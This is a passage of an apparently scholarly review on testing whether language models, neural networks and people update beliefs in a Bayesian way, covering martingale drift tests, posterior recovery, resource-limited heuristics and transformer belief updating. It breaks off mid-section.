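Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use a clinical trial of 100 patients to show why drift in a model's forecasts matters in practice. The company has results for 50 patients and uses a language model to simulate the rest. If the forecasts drift as the model adds simulated patients, its prediction for patient 51 depends on whether it has already simulated the others.

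Three experiments tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several GPT models up to GPT-4, all since replaced by newer models. They checked whether the average of each model's generated values shifted along the sequence and whether earlier values predicted later changes. The results were compared with the range that a Bayesian model produced under the same procedure.

- **Coin flips.** The prompt contained 50 flips. Most models stayed within the Bayesian range while generating 25 more, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three biases. Failures were more frequent when the models generated 100.
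- **Bell-curve measurements.** With 100 measurements in the prompt and 50 generated, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed.
- **Patients described in words.** The prompt listed whether each of 80 patients had a symptom and a disease. Both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, failed.

Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly the models' implied uncertainty about a coin's bias shrank as the prompt grew longer. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, it shrank more slowly than Bayes' rule requires. They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

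The failures on long sequences are the hardest to interpret because small errors accumulate, as the researchers acknowledge. A model that makes an error at 1 per cent of steps has a 22 per cent chance of making at least one in 25 steps and a 63 per cent chance in 100. The experiments show that these models were not exact Bayesian learners, but some may still have approximated Bayesian inference well over short stretches.

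Passing the test shows even less, because the delta rule passes it. If its forecast is q, it draws heads with probability q and moves to 0.7q + 0.3, or draws tails with probability 1 − q and moves to 0.7q. On average, its new forecast is

q(0.7q + 0.3) + (1 − q)(0.7q) = 0.7q + 0.3q = q

The same holds at every later step, so the average forecast stays the same. The exact Bayesian learner for the switching coin violates this martingale property. After HHHTTT, it gives heads a probability of 0.309 on the next flip, but its forecast for the flip after that averages 0.347 because the coin may have switched by then. Exact Bayesian inference must satisfy the martingale property only when the order of the data doesn't matter, and even then the property is weaker than exchangeability.

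The test is more demanding when it uses real observations. If the coins' biases are uniformly distributed, the flip after HHHTTT lands heads half the time, so the delta rule's forecast of 0.284 rises by 0.065 on average. The current forecast can therefore be used to predict which way it will move on average, which is impossible with a Bayesian whose prior matches the coins. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies a similar idea to reasoning in language models. It regresses the change in a model's belief on its initial belief and treats a nonzero slope as a violation. The paper focuses mainly on entrenchment, where a model's initial opinion predicts how its reasoning will change that opinion.

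Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the original coin-flip test to ordinary questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in one sequence, so that each answer could influence the next. The probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Most of the drift disappeared when the sequence started with five answers that the model had given independently.

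Kim and colleagues note that the martingale property requires a level average, but a level average does not prove that the property holds. They also fine-tuned models with a penalty on drift in the average, which reduced it. A model can therefore pass this test because fine-tuning made it consistent with itself, whether or not its answers follow from the evidence.

### Recovering a learner's implied beliefs

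A single forecast of the next flip reveals only the mean of the learner's posterior. A Beta(4, 4) posterior and a Beta(40, 40) posterior both forecast 0.5, although a learner with the second is far more certain that the coin is nearly fair. The forecasts differ only after more flips. One more head moves the first to 0.556 and the second to 0.506.

Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, use this fact to recover the whole posterior from a trained transformer. The procedure, predictive Monte Carlo, has three steps:

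1. Give the transformer some flips and let it extend the sequence a long way with its own samples.
2. Record the proportion of heads in the completed sequence, as one draw from the posterior over the coin's bias.
3. Repeat many times, so that the recorded proportions trace out the posterior.

With an empty prompt, the same steps recover the prior. For a transformer trained on coins with uniformly drawn biases, the recovered prior was close to uniform. After a prompt with 5 heads and 27 tails, the recovered posterior was close to the exact posterior, Beta(6, 28).

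The delta rule satisfies the martingale property, but comparing its recovered prior with its recovered posterior shows that the two are inconsistent under Bayes' rule. When the rule runs on its own samples, each run of heads makes further heads more likely, and eventually it produces only heads or only tails. Its implied prior is therefore that the coin always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability. After one head, a Bayesian with that prior would be certain that the coin always lands heads, but the delta rule's implied posterior gives this a probability of only 0.65.

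Aswadi and colleagues applied the method to regression, urns and Markov chains. It reproduced the shift from the memorizing to the generalizing predictor as the number of training tasks grew. They also found that a transformer trained on eight regression tasks had the expected prior and the expected posterior on those tasks, but on prompts from new tasks its recovered posterior did not match either predictor's posterior.

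The transformer may really have held different beliefs there, or the method may have failed. The method is valid only if the sequences the transformer generates become exchangeable in the long run (or, for Markov chains, satisfy a similar condition), and nobody has shown this for a trained transformer. Attempts on TabPFN, a transformer for tabular data, were inconclusive because they needed too many samples.

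### Changing the prior or the noise after training

A learner can also give Bayesian answers by memorising what worked in training. Suppose someone has to locate a target from a noisy cue. If the target's position and the noise both follow bell curves, the Bayesian estimate is a weighted average of the cue and the centre of the prior, and the weight on the cue is

prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

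With a prior standard deviation of 2 cm and a noise standard deviation of 1 cm, the Bayesian weight on the observation is 0.8. A person who gets feedback on hundreds of trials could find 0.8 by trial and error without representing either variance. But if the noise standard deviation then rises to 2 cm, a Bayesian can lower the weight to 0.5 on the first trial, whereas someone who has only memorised a weight has to learn a new one.

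Maloney and Mamassian (2009) proposed this kind of test, which they called "Bayesian transfer", in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*. *A Biased Bayesian Inference for Decision-Making and Cognitive Control* recommends it partly to answer critics who say that Bayesian models have too many adjustable parts to be falsifiable. The delta rule would fail the test because it has no prior to change. A learner using the rule who found out that all the coins were nearly fair, with biases following a Beta(50, 50) distribution, would still forecast 0.829 after three heads, while the Bayesian forecast would be 0.515.

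Results for people fall in between. In *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, participants practised with every combination of two priors and two noise levels, and were then given a third, noisier cue. They gave the new cue less weight, but the adjustment was too small.

People may misjudge the variances but still combine them correctly, so Lin, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Are we really Bayesian?*, estimated each participant's own prior and noise variances from the training trials. Participants used five splashes to guess where a coin had fallen into a pond, and received no feedback on the coin's position during the test. The transfer score is the participant's actual change in weight divided by the change predicted from those estimates. A score of 1 matches Bayes' rule, and 0 means no transfer.

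When the test paired a familiar prior with a familiar noise level for the first time, scores averaged about 0.5. In a second experiment, which tested a new noise level, the median score was about 0.85 when that level lay between two familiar ones but 0.35 to 0.40 when it lay outside them. Lin and colleagues replicated both experiments with new participants.

A Bayesian who represents the noise explicitly should do equally well inside and outside the familiar range. Lin and colleagues suggest that people instead learn an approximate mapping from evidence to beliefs, which works best close to what they have experienced. The exact scores in the second experiment deserve some caution, because the measure becomes unreliable when people rely almost entirely on the splashes, as most did there.

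The test is also unfair if the learner has no information about what changed. Training a neural network on a single noise level in effect gives it a prior that rules out all others, so even exact Bayesian inference with that prior would not adjust to a new level. Researchers can avoid this by training the network on a range of noise levels, indicating the level on each trial, and testing it on a level left out of training.

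### Comparing internal states

The tests so far use only forecasts and choices. Mikulik and colleagues' simulation test also uses internal states, requiring a translation that matches the states of one machine to those of another. They placed the translated state in the second machine and compared its next output with the first machine's. They did this in both directions, and the results differed.

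Translating the states of a trained LSTM into those of the exact Bayesian solution gave outputs that agreed closely, but agreement was sometimes poor in the opposite direction. The proposed explanation is that the sequences HTH and THH leave the Bayesian solution in the same state, two heads and one tail, but may leave the LSTM in two different states, and a translation can't map one state to two. The LSTM had apparently kept some information about order that the exact solution discards, which nothing in its training discouraged.

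Comparing outputs is essential because the delta rule's states can appear to match those of the Bayesian solution even when the forecasts differ. With exact arithmetic, the delta rule ends with a different forecast for every sequence of a given length, so a sufficiently flexible translator could recover the numbers of heads and tails from the forecast alone. It would translate a delta-rule forecast of 0.284 into "three heads, three tails", for which the Bayesian solution forecasts 0.5.

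Researchers can also change a model's internal state and check whether its forecast changes. Chlon and colleagues found that they could read the number of heads and the number of flips from a Qwen model's internal state almost perfectly. They then copied a small part of the state from one prompt into another with different counts. In the coin task, this moved the model's preference between heads and tails more than 85 per cent of the way to its value on the first prompt, while copying random parts of the same size had almost no effect. This shows that the model uses information about the counts, but not that it combines them as a Bayesian would, since a model that predicted the raw frequency would also depend on them.

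All these comparisons require a guess about which algorithm to look for. In *Inferring Inference*, Raju, Li and colleagues (2023) instead searched a broad family of algorithms in which related variables repeatedly exchange messages about their probabilities. They recorded the activity of a simulated brain and recovered its variables, the connections between them and the rule for passing messages. The simulated brain belonged to the family that the method assumes, so a real brain would be a much harder test.

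### Loosening the resource limit

As with the extra memory states in the coin problem, a researcher can loosen a resource limit and check whether the error shrinks as theory predicts. For a long series of flips from a uniformly drawn coin, the best forecaster that uses only the last k flips estimates the bias with a mean squared error of 1/(6(k + 2)), which is 0.028 for four flips and 0.014 for ten. If a network with a ten-flip window has a noticeably larger error, something besides the window is adding to the error.

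Mikulik and colleagues ran a version of this test with networks that had no memory and saw only a fixed number of recent observations. Short windows badly hurt performance. In some tasks, networks with a window covering the whole 20-step episode performed almost as well as the LSTMs. In others, performance stopped improving before that, so a shortage of stored observations cannot be the full explanation.

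Adding capacity can also make a network easier to train, which makes any improvement harder to interpret. Mikulik and colleagues found that three units per layer were in principle enough for their prediction tasks, but networks that small took longer to train and gave more erratic results. If a researcher had stopped training early, the small networks would have seemed to have too little capacity when they only needed more training.

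The delta rule's long-run error of 0.029 is almost the same as that of the best forecaster that uses only the last four flips. A researcher could tell the two apart by changing the fifth most recent flip from tails to heads, which raises the delta rule's forecast by 0.072 and leaves the other forecast unchanged.

### Which shortcut produces which error

Cheap substitutes for exact inference fail in different ways, so the pattern of errors is often a better clue than their size.

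| Substitute | Typical errors | How to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| **Delta rule with a constant rate** | Gives recent observations too much weight; never settles, however much data it sees | Reorder the observations |
| **A few samples from the posterior** | Right on average, but gives different answers to the same evidence | Repeat exactly the same sequence |
| **A single point estimate** | Too confident after a few observations; nearly exact after many | Test on very short sequences |
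| **Beliefs added as if independent** | Counts shared evidence twice; misses what observations mean in combination | Present evidence that is partly redundant |

No single test detects every departure from Bayesian inference. The raw frequency, which is a point estimate, gives the right answer of 0.5 for both HHHTTT and TTTHHH, but after three heads it forecasts heads with certainty when the Bayesian forecast is 0.8. Adding up beliefs gives the wrong answer when the observations are not independent. Suppose two newspapers report an event, the second copying the first, and each report alone favours the event by 4 to 1. The correct odds are 4 to 1, but a learner that adds the log evidence from both reports arrives at 16 to 1.

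The first two substitutes, sampling and the delta rule, are easy to confuse because both give forecasts that scatter around the Bayesian answer. After HHHTTT, a learner that forecasts with a single bias drawn from its posterior matches the Bayesian forecast of 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.167. Averaging four draws halves that deviation. The delta rule's forecasts for HHHTTT and TTTHHH also average 0.5, but each is off by 0.216. A researcher who recorded only the number of heads would mistake both learners for noisy Bayesians. Repeating the same sequence distinguishes them, because only the sampling learner's forecast changes.

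A researcher should separately measure random noise, order effects and bias. Random noise is how much the forecasts vary when the sequence is identical. Order effects are the additional variation when only the order changes. They look like noise, but anyone who knows the algorithm can fully predict them. Bias is how far the average forecast lies from the Bayesian answer.

Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and colleagues (2021), in *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference*, show that the kind of resource limit affects which of these appears. Their imaginary learner computes the correct update after each flip but then settles for a distribution that is cheaper to hold. It minimises

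divergence from the Bayesian posterior + λ × cost of the chosen distribution

where λ sets how much the cost matters. They consider two costs.

The first is a penalty on sharply peaked beliefs. The best compromise is to multiply the counts of heads and tails, including the latest flip, by 1/(1 + λ) after every flip, so older flips count for less and less. With λ = 0.1, the learner forecasts a 0.451 probability of heads after HHHTTT and 0.549 after TTTHHH. Its forecasts keep fluctuating with recent flips and are, on average, too close to one half. For a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, they average 0.833.

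The second is a penalty on beliefs that make the world hard to predict. This learner has no order effects, and its errors are in the opposite direction. With λ = 0.5, it eventually concludes that a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time has a 0.68 probability of heads. If λ is above 1, it believes that a fair coin is biased towards heads or tails, and on average it favours the same side for 82 per cent of a long experiment.

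The precision cost gives some support to the idea that a limited learner ends up with a simple algorithm. The model does not assume forgetting, yet the optimal compromise is a pair of fading counts that can be written in one line. But Prat-Carrabin and colleagues chose the costs for their plausibility without testing them against data, and they do not claim that people carry out this exact calculation.

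They also note that other researchers attribute the same forgetting to a belief that the world keeps changing. They argue that the cost account is easier to test, because a fixed cost predicts how errors should vary with the coin's bias, whereas explaining the errors by mistaken beliefs also requires specifying how those beliefs change between experiments. Most experiments on how people infer probabilities have used two equally likely outcomes, which are poorly suited to testing the cost account because, with a fair coin, the precision cost produces no average bias and a mild unpredictability cost eventually produces no error.

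## Heuristics in people and small recurrent networks

Prat-Carrabin and colleagues specified a penalty and calculated which rule is best under it. Researchers can instead train a neural network with the penalty built in, see what rule it learns, and check whether people follow the same one. In their review of meta-learned models, Binz and colleagues count this as an advantage over hand-built Bayesian models, because researchers can easily make the learned algorithm more or less complex.

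### A price on precision

Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022), in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, studied choices between two options described by several cues, such as two films that differ in average rating, awards and director. In each task, the option with the larger weighted sum of four cues was usually better, though noise sometimes reversed the result. The learner made ten choices without being told the weights, found out after each one which option was better, and then started again with new weights.

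The ideal observer approximates Bayesian inference by keeping an estimate and an uncertainty for each cue weight. The recurrent network learns to produce the same quantities from the cues and results so far, and a fixed formula turns them into a forecast. A heuristic appears as a pattern in the four weight estimates. Estimates of (1, 0, 0, 0) mean that the network relies on a single cue, while (1, 1, 1, 1) means that it weights all cues equally, which is tallying for numerical cues. Because the formula always computes a weighted sum, the network could produce either of these heuristics but not a rule that isn't a weighted sum.

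The resource limit is a penalty on description length, the same kind that Binz and Endres had used for gambling. It works as follows:

1. Ordinary training gives each connection in the network a single strength. Here, training gives it a bell curve of possible strengths, and the network draws from these curves whenever it runs.
2. A narrow curve fixes a strength to many digits, which takes many bits to write down. A wide curve takes few bits, and a connection set to zero takes none.
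3. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of all the curves from a fixed prior measures the total length.
4. Training minimises

total log loss over the ten choices + β × description length

where β sets the price of each unit of length. When β is zero, only the loss matters, and the network approximates the Bayesian answer.

Under Binz and colleagues' prior, describing a connection's strength to within 1 per cent takes 2.3 nats more than describing it to within 10 per cent. In their main simulations β was 0.01, so the extra digit is worth including only if it lowers the loss by more than 0.023 nats over ten choices. A network with no connections would forecast 50 per cent every time and lose 6.9 nats. The best penalised network must have a lower total than this, so its description must be shorter than about 690 nats, or 1,000 bits. That is enough to describe fewer than 240 of the network's roughly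 52,000 connections at 10 per cent precision.

### Whether the limit or the information produces the heuristic

Binz and colleagues trained networks on three kinds of task. In the first, they sorted the cues by importance. In the second, they flipped the signs of some cues so that a higher value always counted in an option's favour. In the third, they did neither. They then used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequal the estimated cue weights were. With four cues, the coefficient is 0 when all the weights are equal, 0.25 when they are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and 0.75 when one cue has all the weight.

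| Training tasks | Network with the penalty | Network without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **Cues sorted by importance** | Relies on one cue throughout | Leans towards one cue at first, then often combines several |
| **All cues count in favour** | Weights the cues almost equally throughout | Weights them fairly equally at first, then less so |
| **Neither** | Gives the cues individual weights | Gives the cues individual weights |

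The network therefore kept using a heuristic only when it had both the penalty and the information. Without the penalty, it stopped using the heuristic as results came in, and even the penalised network did not use one if it lacked the information.

The prior over the cue weights may explain this. Binz and colleagues drew the weights from a bell curve centred on zero. If all the weights are made positive, each has the same average, 0.80, so before any feedback a Bayesian would weight the cues equally too. If the four cues are sorted by importance, the largest weight has an average size of 1.46 and the smallest 0.26, so most of the useful information is in the first cue. The learner still has to find out whether that cue counts for or against an option. A network could use later feedback to learn how the current task differs from the average one, but this takes extra connections, which the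 penalty discourages. The penalised network therefore probably keeps the best starting assumption and adjusts it little. When the cues are unsorted and their signs unknown, no starting assumption helps, and the network has to learn from feedback.

### Choosing between aliens

Binz and colleagues tested these predictions on students, who guessed which of two aliens would win a sports competition. Each student did 30 tasks of ten choices. With four cues, an ideal observer would get the tenth choice right 85 per cent of the time.

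| What students knew about the cues | Cues | Students | Correct choices | Model that fitted most students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Their order of importance** | 4 | 28 | 68% | Single cue (23 of 28) |
| **Higher values always help** | 4 | 24 | 74% | Equal weighting (24 of 24) |
| **Neither** | 2 | 27 | 72% | Penalised network (22 of 27) |
| **Neither (original version)** | 4 | 23 | 57% | Penalised network (9 of 23) |

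For the first two experiments, the counts come from a comparison that left out the penalised network because its predictions there overlapped with those of the heuristics. When Binz and colleagues added the network and pooled all the students, it fitted better than any other model. In the first experiment, for instance, it could also account for students who used more than one cue. In the second, it captured how well students did on the first choice, before they had any feedback.

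These results are striking because earlier experiments had mostly found heuristics when information was expensive or hard to remember, whereas here participants could see all the cues on the screen for free. But the first two experiments put the ideal observer at a disadvantage. Binz and colleagues did not adjust its prior for the order or direction of the cues, while the single-cue model used the order and the equal-weighting model assumed that all cues point the same way. Some of the heuristics' advantage may come from this extra information, so a Bayesian model whose prior included it would have been a fairer comparison.

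The students may also have taken the heuristic from the instructions. Someone who reads that the most predictive attribute is at the top has an obvious reason to look there first. Accuracy did not improve from one task to the next. Binz and colleagues take this as a sign that people had acquired their strategies before the experiment, but the result would be the same if the instructions had suggested the strategy.

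The result for the case without hints is the least certain. In the original version with four cues, only 14 of the 23 students did better than chance, so their choices gave little evidence of their strategies. Binz and colleagues then reduced the number of cues to two. The clear result comes from this two-cue version, which differs from the first two experiments in difficulty as well as in what students knew.

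Binz and colleagues estimated each student's limit by choosing the best-fitting value of β from seven candidates, rather than measuring the limit itself. Students with a higher fitted β answered faster in all three experiments, which is the check that Binz and Endres had suggested. But students who look at only one cue will answer quickly whether they do so because of limited resources or for another reason, such as boredom.

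Binz and colleagues propose changing the limit by giving people a second task to occupy their memory, and they cite a similar, older experiment. Bröder and Schiffer (2003) had people recall the cues, and classified 72 per cent of them as users of take-the-best when their working memory was heavily loaded, compared with 56 per cent when it was not. The change is in the predicted direction, though more than half used the heuristic even without the load.

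### Opposite errors from one limit

A limited learner's errors can also depend on what it practised. Binz and colleagues compare their network with those in *A theory of learning to infer* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2020). Dasgupta and colleagues trained networks to approximate the posterior from information about a problem's prior and likelihood. By restricting the networks' size, they reproduced many human errors of judgement, including base-rate neglect (giving the prior too little weight) and conservatism (giving the evidence too little weight).

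These two errors are opposites, so it may seem odd that the same limit can explain both. A simple calculation shows how it can. In log-odds, the exact answer is a sum:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + log-likelihood ratio of the evidence

Suppose a learner can use only one of the two terms and has to replace the other with its average, which is zero. If the prior log-odds in its training questions have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the evidence has a standard deviation of 2, dropping the prior gives a mean squared error of 0.25, and dropping the evidence gives 4. The best limited learner therefore ignores the prior. If the two standard deviations are swapped, it ignores the evidence.

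Both learners are then asked about a disease that affects 1 person in 100. The patient has tested positive, a result 9 times as likely in people with the disease as in people without it. The correct probability that the patient has the disease is 8.3 per cent. The learner that ignores priors answers 90 per cent, and the one that ignores evidence answers 1 per cent. Each learner uses the best rule for its own training questions, and neither rule could be simpler. A researcher who knew a learner's capacity but not its training questions could not predict which error it would make.

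Dasgupta and colleagues trained their networks to match the posterior, whereas Binz and colleagues trained theirs to predict outcomes. Without resource limits, the two methods lead to similar algorithms. Binz and colleagues expect the algorithms to differ when resources are scarce, because a limited learner has to give something up, and the best thing to give up depends on how the learner is scored.

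### Changing the limits in a maze task

In *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing*, Ramadan, Tang and colleagues (2025) changed the limits directly, though only in networks. Their task uses an H-shaped maze. A ball enters from above, becomes invisible, turns left or right, and then turns up or down to one of four exits. Three clicks mark the first turn, the second turn and the arrival. The ball's speed is known, and the two intervals between clicks show how long it spent in each arm.

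Suppose the left arm takes 0.4 seconds to cross and the right arm 0.6. On the left, the upper and lower arms both take 0.5 seconds. On the right, the upper arm takes 0.3 and the lower one 0.7. Someone whose timing errors are about 15 per cent hears intervals of 0.47 and 0.31 seconds. Ramadan and colleagues compared four strategies for finding the exit:

- **Optimal.** Multiply the likelihoods of the two intervals for each exit and choose the best. Here the upper right exit has a probability of 90 per cent.
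- **Hierarchical.** Choose a side from the first interval alone, then choose up or down. The first interval favours left by 2.2 to 1, so this strategy goes left and has to guess between two equal arms.
- **Postdictive.** Wait for both intervals, add up the evidence for the two exits on each side, choose a side, and then choose up or down. In this example it also finds the upper right exit.
- **Counterfactual.** Start like the hierarchical strategy, but if the second interval fits neither arm on the chosen side, go back and consider the other side from memory. Here 0.31 seconds is far from 0.5, so the strategy would probably switch.

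In an online experiment with 47 people, the counterfactual model fitted best, but the comparison was somewhat uneven. Ramadan and colleagues measured each person's timing noise in a separate task and gave the other three models no further adjustable parameters, while they fitted the counterfactual model's switching threshold and memory noise to the choices. They tested all the models on held-out data, which guards against overfitting, but an optimal model with adjustable noise might also have fitted better. Eye movements provide separate support, although from only four people. Their gaze tended to move to one side early and crossed to the other side after the last click more often when the first move had been wrong.

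Further experiments looked for the limits that lead people to use this strategy. When people had to follow four invisible balls at once, they did worse than their timing noise alone would predict, which suggests that they have trouble weighing several possibilities in parallel. Their judgements also became noisier when they heard the clicks before seeing the maze, because they had to go back over remembered intervals. People with noisier memories were less likely to ask for a hidden half of the maze when it contained the answer, though this relation explained only about 17 per cent of the variation between people.

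Ramadan and colleagues then trained recurrent networks with 128 units under different combinations of constraints. The first was an attention bottleneck. Instead of all four vertical arms, the network saw a blend:

visible upper arm = h × left upper arm + (1 − h) × right upper arm

and likewise for the lower arms, where h is the network's current preference for the left, between 0 and 1. A network that has settled on the left therefore sees only the left arms. The second constraint was memory noise, which distorted the remembered intervals each time the network changed sides after the last click. The third concerned the training signal. Some networks learned to name the true exit, and others learned to name the exit that best fitted the noisy intervals they had received. Ramadan and colleagues call this a rationality constraint, but it does not limit the network's resources.

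| Attention bottleneck | Training target | Memory noise | Strategy closest to the network's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No** | Either | None | Optimal |
| **Yes** | True exit | With or without | Hierarchical |
| **Yes** | Best-fitting exit | None | Optimal |
| **Yes** | Best-fitting exit | Yes | Counterfactual |

The unconstrained network was optimal, and only the network with all three constraints behaved like people. The argument from limited capacity predicts this kind of result, but part of it was built in because, as Ramadan and colleagues acknowledge, the bottleneck in effect forces the network to solve the task hierarchically. The network still had to learn when to revise a choice.

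The second and third rows raise a problem for the argument. Without memory noise, the networks in both rows had the same bottleneck and number of units, and no penalty for changing sides. Yet one kind learned the hierarchical strategy and the other chose almost optimally. The difference came from the training target, so the resource limits alone did not determine the algorithm. Networks with a bottleneck could still behave near-optimally as long as they could look at both sides in turn.

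The most informative result came from varying the memory noise while keeping everything else fixed. The noise level is the typical size of the distortion relative to the interval. Below 0.2, the network's choices were indistinguishable from those of the optimal strategy. Between 0.2 and 1.0 they matched the counterfactual strategy, and above 1.0 they matched the hierarchical one, because the network rarely changed sides. Ramadan and colleagues conclude that these strategies may be regions of a continuum rather than separate algorithms. Arumugam and colleagues' agent similarly moved between familiar rules as the penalty on information increased. If the strategies do form a continuum, a researcher can write each region down as a simple rule, but the rule will be less accurate near the boundaries.

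### Choices that one or two numbers can predict

A researcher can also start from behaviour and look for the smallest network that reproduces it. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, did this for six tasks and eight datasets from monkeys, rats, mice and people. In all the tasks, the subject chooses repeatedly between actions whose rewards change over time. The networks learned to predict each subject's next choice from earlier choices and rewards, rather than to earn rewards themselves.

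Networks with one to four units usually predicted the animals' choices as well as larger networks did, and better than over 30 classical models, including ideal Bayesian observers, though the improvements were sometimes small. Most such classical models use a delta rule, which moves the value of the chosen action towards the reward it produced. As a control, Ji-An and colleagues simulated agents that followed known rules. Tiny networks with the correct number of units predicted these agents' choices as well as the true rules did.

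One of the strategies they found came from a monkey that chose between two options, one paying off 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, with occasional swaps. Suppose the monkey values option A at 0.8 and option B at 0.3, then chooses A and gets nothing. With a learning rate of 0.3, the two accounts of what happens to A's value are:

- **Ordinary delta rule:** new value = 0.8 + 0.3 × (0 − 0.8) = 0.56
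- **Drift to the other option:** new value = 0.8 + 0.3 × (0.3 − 0.8) = 0.65

After three failures in a row, the ordinary rule lowers A to 0.27, below B, so the monkey should prefer B. Under the other rule, A falls to 0.47, and further failures bring it closer to 0.3 but never below, so they make the monkey indifferent but never make it prefer B. An exact Bayesian that began with even odds and ignored the possibility of a swap would go much further than either rule, lowering its probability that A is the better option to 7 per cent after three failures.

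Ji-An and colleagues found this pattern in a two-unit network by plotting how each result changed the activity of its units. To test the drift separately, they added it to a classical model as a one-line rule. This model did better than versions in which values fade to zero, and almost as well as the network.

In another task, each action usually led to one of two places but sometimes to the other, and rewards depended on the place. When an unusual transition led to a reward, an ordinary delta rule would favour repeating the action. A learner that knows the transitions would favour the other action, because it leads to the rewarding place more often. Several animals instead moved towards indifference between the two actions. This departure from the classical models may have been useful, since animals that showed it more strongly tended to earn more rewards.

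The networks are "tiny" in how much they remember from one choice to the next. Those with one or two units still have 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, compared with 2 to 10 in the classical models. A learner can therefore have a very small memory and still update it with a complicated rule. Someone has to study the network, as Ji-An and colleagues did, to find a simple way to write the rule down.

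The best networks for the three human tasks had 5 to 20 units, more than those for the animal tasks, although networks with 2 to 4 units still did better than classical models that tracked the same number of quantities. The human tasks had more actions or more kinds of reward, so the difference may not be due to species. Each person made only 150 to 200 choices, too few to train a network from scratch, so Ji-An and colleagues first trained a large network on everyone's data and then trained a small network to imitate it for each person.

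These results do not show that a resource limit caused the behaviour. The networks were small because small ones predicted well, and nobody changed what the animals could remember or compute. A small number of units is not a sign of limited capacity in these tasks, because an exact Bayesian that knows how the monkey's task works needs only one number, its current probability that A is the better option. The evidence that the monkey is not such a Bayesian comes from how its preferences change.

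Ji-An and colleagues also applied their plots to a recurrent network trained to earn rewards in a two-place version of the task. It behaved much like a one-number Bayesian and unlike the animals. It still made small errors that depended on the order of earlier results, much as Mikulik and colleagues' networks kept information that the exact solution discards. Before training finished, its internal states resembled no known model, so a learner that is still improving may have no simple description even if its final algorithm does.

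### Melodies stored as programs

In all these experiments, a researcher could list the possible answers. Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026), in *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*, studied a problem with far more hypotheses. People had to remember melodies, and the model assumes that they store each one as a short program. For example, the notes D E F B B B B become "climb three notes from D, then play B four times". There are too many possible programs for exact inference over all of them to be feasible.

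The model has limits on both memory and computation. Its memory limit sets the quantity to minimise:

number of wrong notes + β × length of the program

A high β makes the learner accept mistakes in return for a shorter program. Two budgets limit the learner's computation. The search budget caps how many candidate programs it can consider, and the backtracking budget caps how many earlier decisions it can revise when later notes do not fit. A learner that hears D E F B may first assume a rising scale with one wrong note. When more Bs follow, it can revise that assumption only if it has some backtracking budget left.

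The learner also keeps a library of programs it has already used, which makes those programs more probable. A program's length is the negative logarithm of its probability, so if a pattern's probability rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, its length falls from 10 bits to 4.3. The learner is also more likely to find the pattern during a short search. What it learns early therefore affects what it can learn easily later, which is what "path-dependent" means in the title. Zhou and colleagues give the learner one library for the current melody and another that carries over between melodies.

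In an online test of the model, 96 people each learned five melodies in segments of about 15 notes. They copied each segment with visual cues, then played it from memory. They got 46 per cent of the notes wrong, compared with 83 per cent for random playing and 64 per cent for a method that predicts each note from the previous one. Many of their mistakes turned the melody into one that a shorter program could produce. These mistakes were about five times as frequent as the next most common kind, repetitions of earlier notes. People also paused at the points where the model switches from one part of a program to the next.

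Zhou and colleagues fitted five models to each person's recall. The model with two libraries was best for 53 of the 96 people. A version with a single library was best for 21, a fixed grammar with no library for 17, and two simpler models of repetition and chunking for the remaining 5. They then used the fitted models to predict new data on how people would continue each melody. The model with two libraries had a log loss of 6.9, compared with 14.2 for the note-to-note method. It was less successful at predicting who would make the most errors in this phase, with a correlation of only 0.23.

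Zhou and colleagues estimated each person's memory and search budgets from the same recall data that the model explains, so it is unsurprising that people with larger fitted budgets made fewer recall errors. The researchers suggest varying time pressure or adding a second task to test whether a smaller budget makes people rely more on their libraries.

The model also fits the argument from limited capacity imperfectly, because a limited learner can reach simple beliefs about the world through a complicated algorithm. The programs that people store are simple, but the procedure that finds them uses two libraries, rules for moving programs between them, a random search and a way of revising earlier choices. It is also a form of approximate Bayesian inference, with a prior over programs and a search that samples only a few of them.

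The learner's clearest departure from exact inference is that its library depends on the order of the melodies. Zhou and colleagues have not yet tested this directly, but they propose giving people the same melodies in different orders. If the model is right, people who hear the basic patterns first should find the later melodies easier and build a richer library. If people are instead exact Bayesians who treat the melodies as exchangeable, they should finish with the same knowledge whatever the order.

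## How transformers approximate belief updating

Researchers know exactly how many layers and heads a transformer has, so they can study how those limits affect a known calculation. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023) studied transformers on regression problems and, according to Feder and Urbanke, found that sufficiently capable ones track the Bayesian predictor. At the time, researchers could only conjecture what less capable ones compute instead. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out a detailed answer for one small network and one small family of processes.

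### The exact update

Each member of the Mess3 family is a hidden Markov model with three states and three matching symbols, both labelled 0, 1 and 2. At every step, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x, or stays in its current state. It then emits the symbol that matches the resulting state with probability α, and otherwise emits one of the other two symbols at random. With x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the process stays in the same state 70 per cent of the time and emits the matching symbol 60 per cent of the time.

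When a 0 appears, an exact observer first allows for the move and then weighs the evidence:

moved = 0.15 + 0.55 × old belief in state 0

new belief in state 0 = 0.6 × moved / (0.6 × moved + 0.2 × (1 − moved))

An observer who starts by giving each of the three states equal probability assigns state 0 a probability of 0.6 after seeing one 0, 0.735 after two and 0.788 after three. Over a long run of 0s, this probability levels off at 0.818, because the chance that the process has just left state 0 offsets the evidence from each new 0.

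A single-layer transformer cannot perform these updates one after another, because its attention heads can only add up information from earlier positions.

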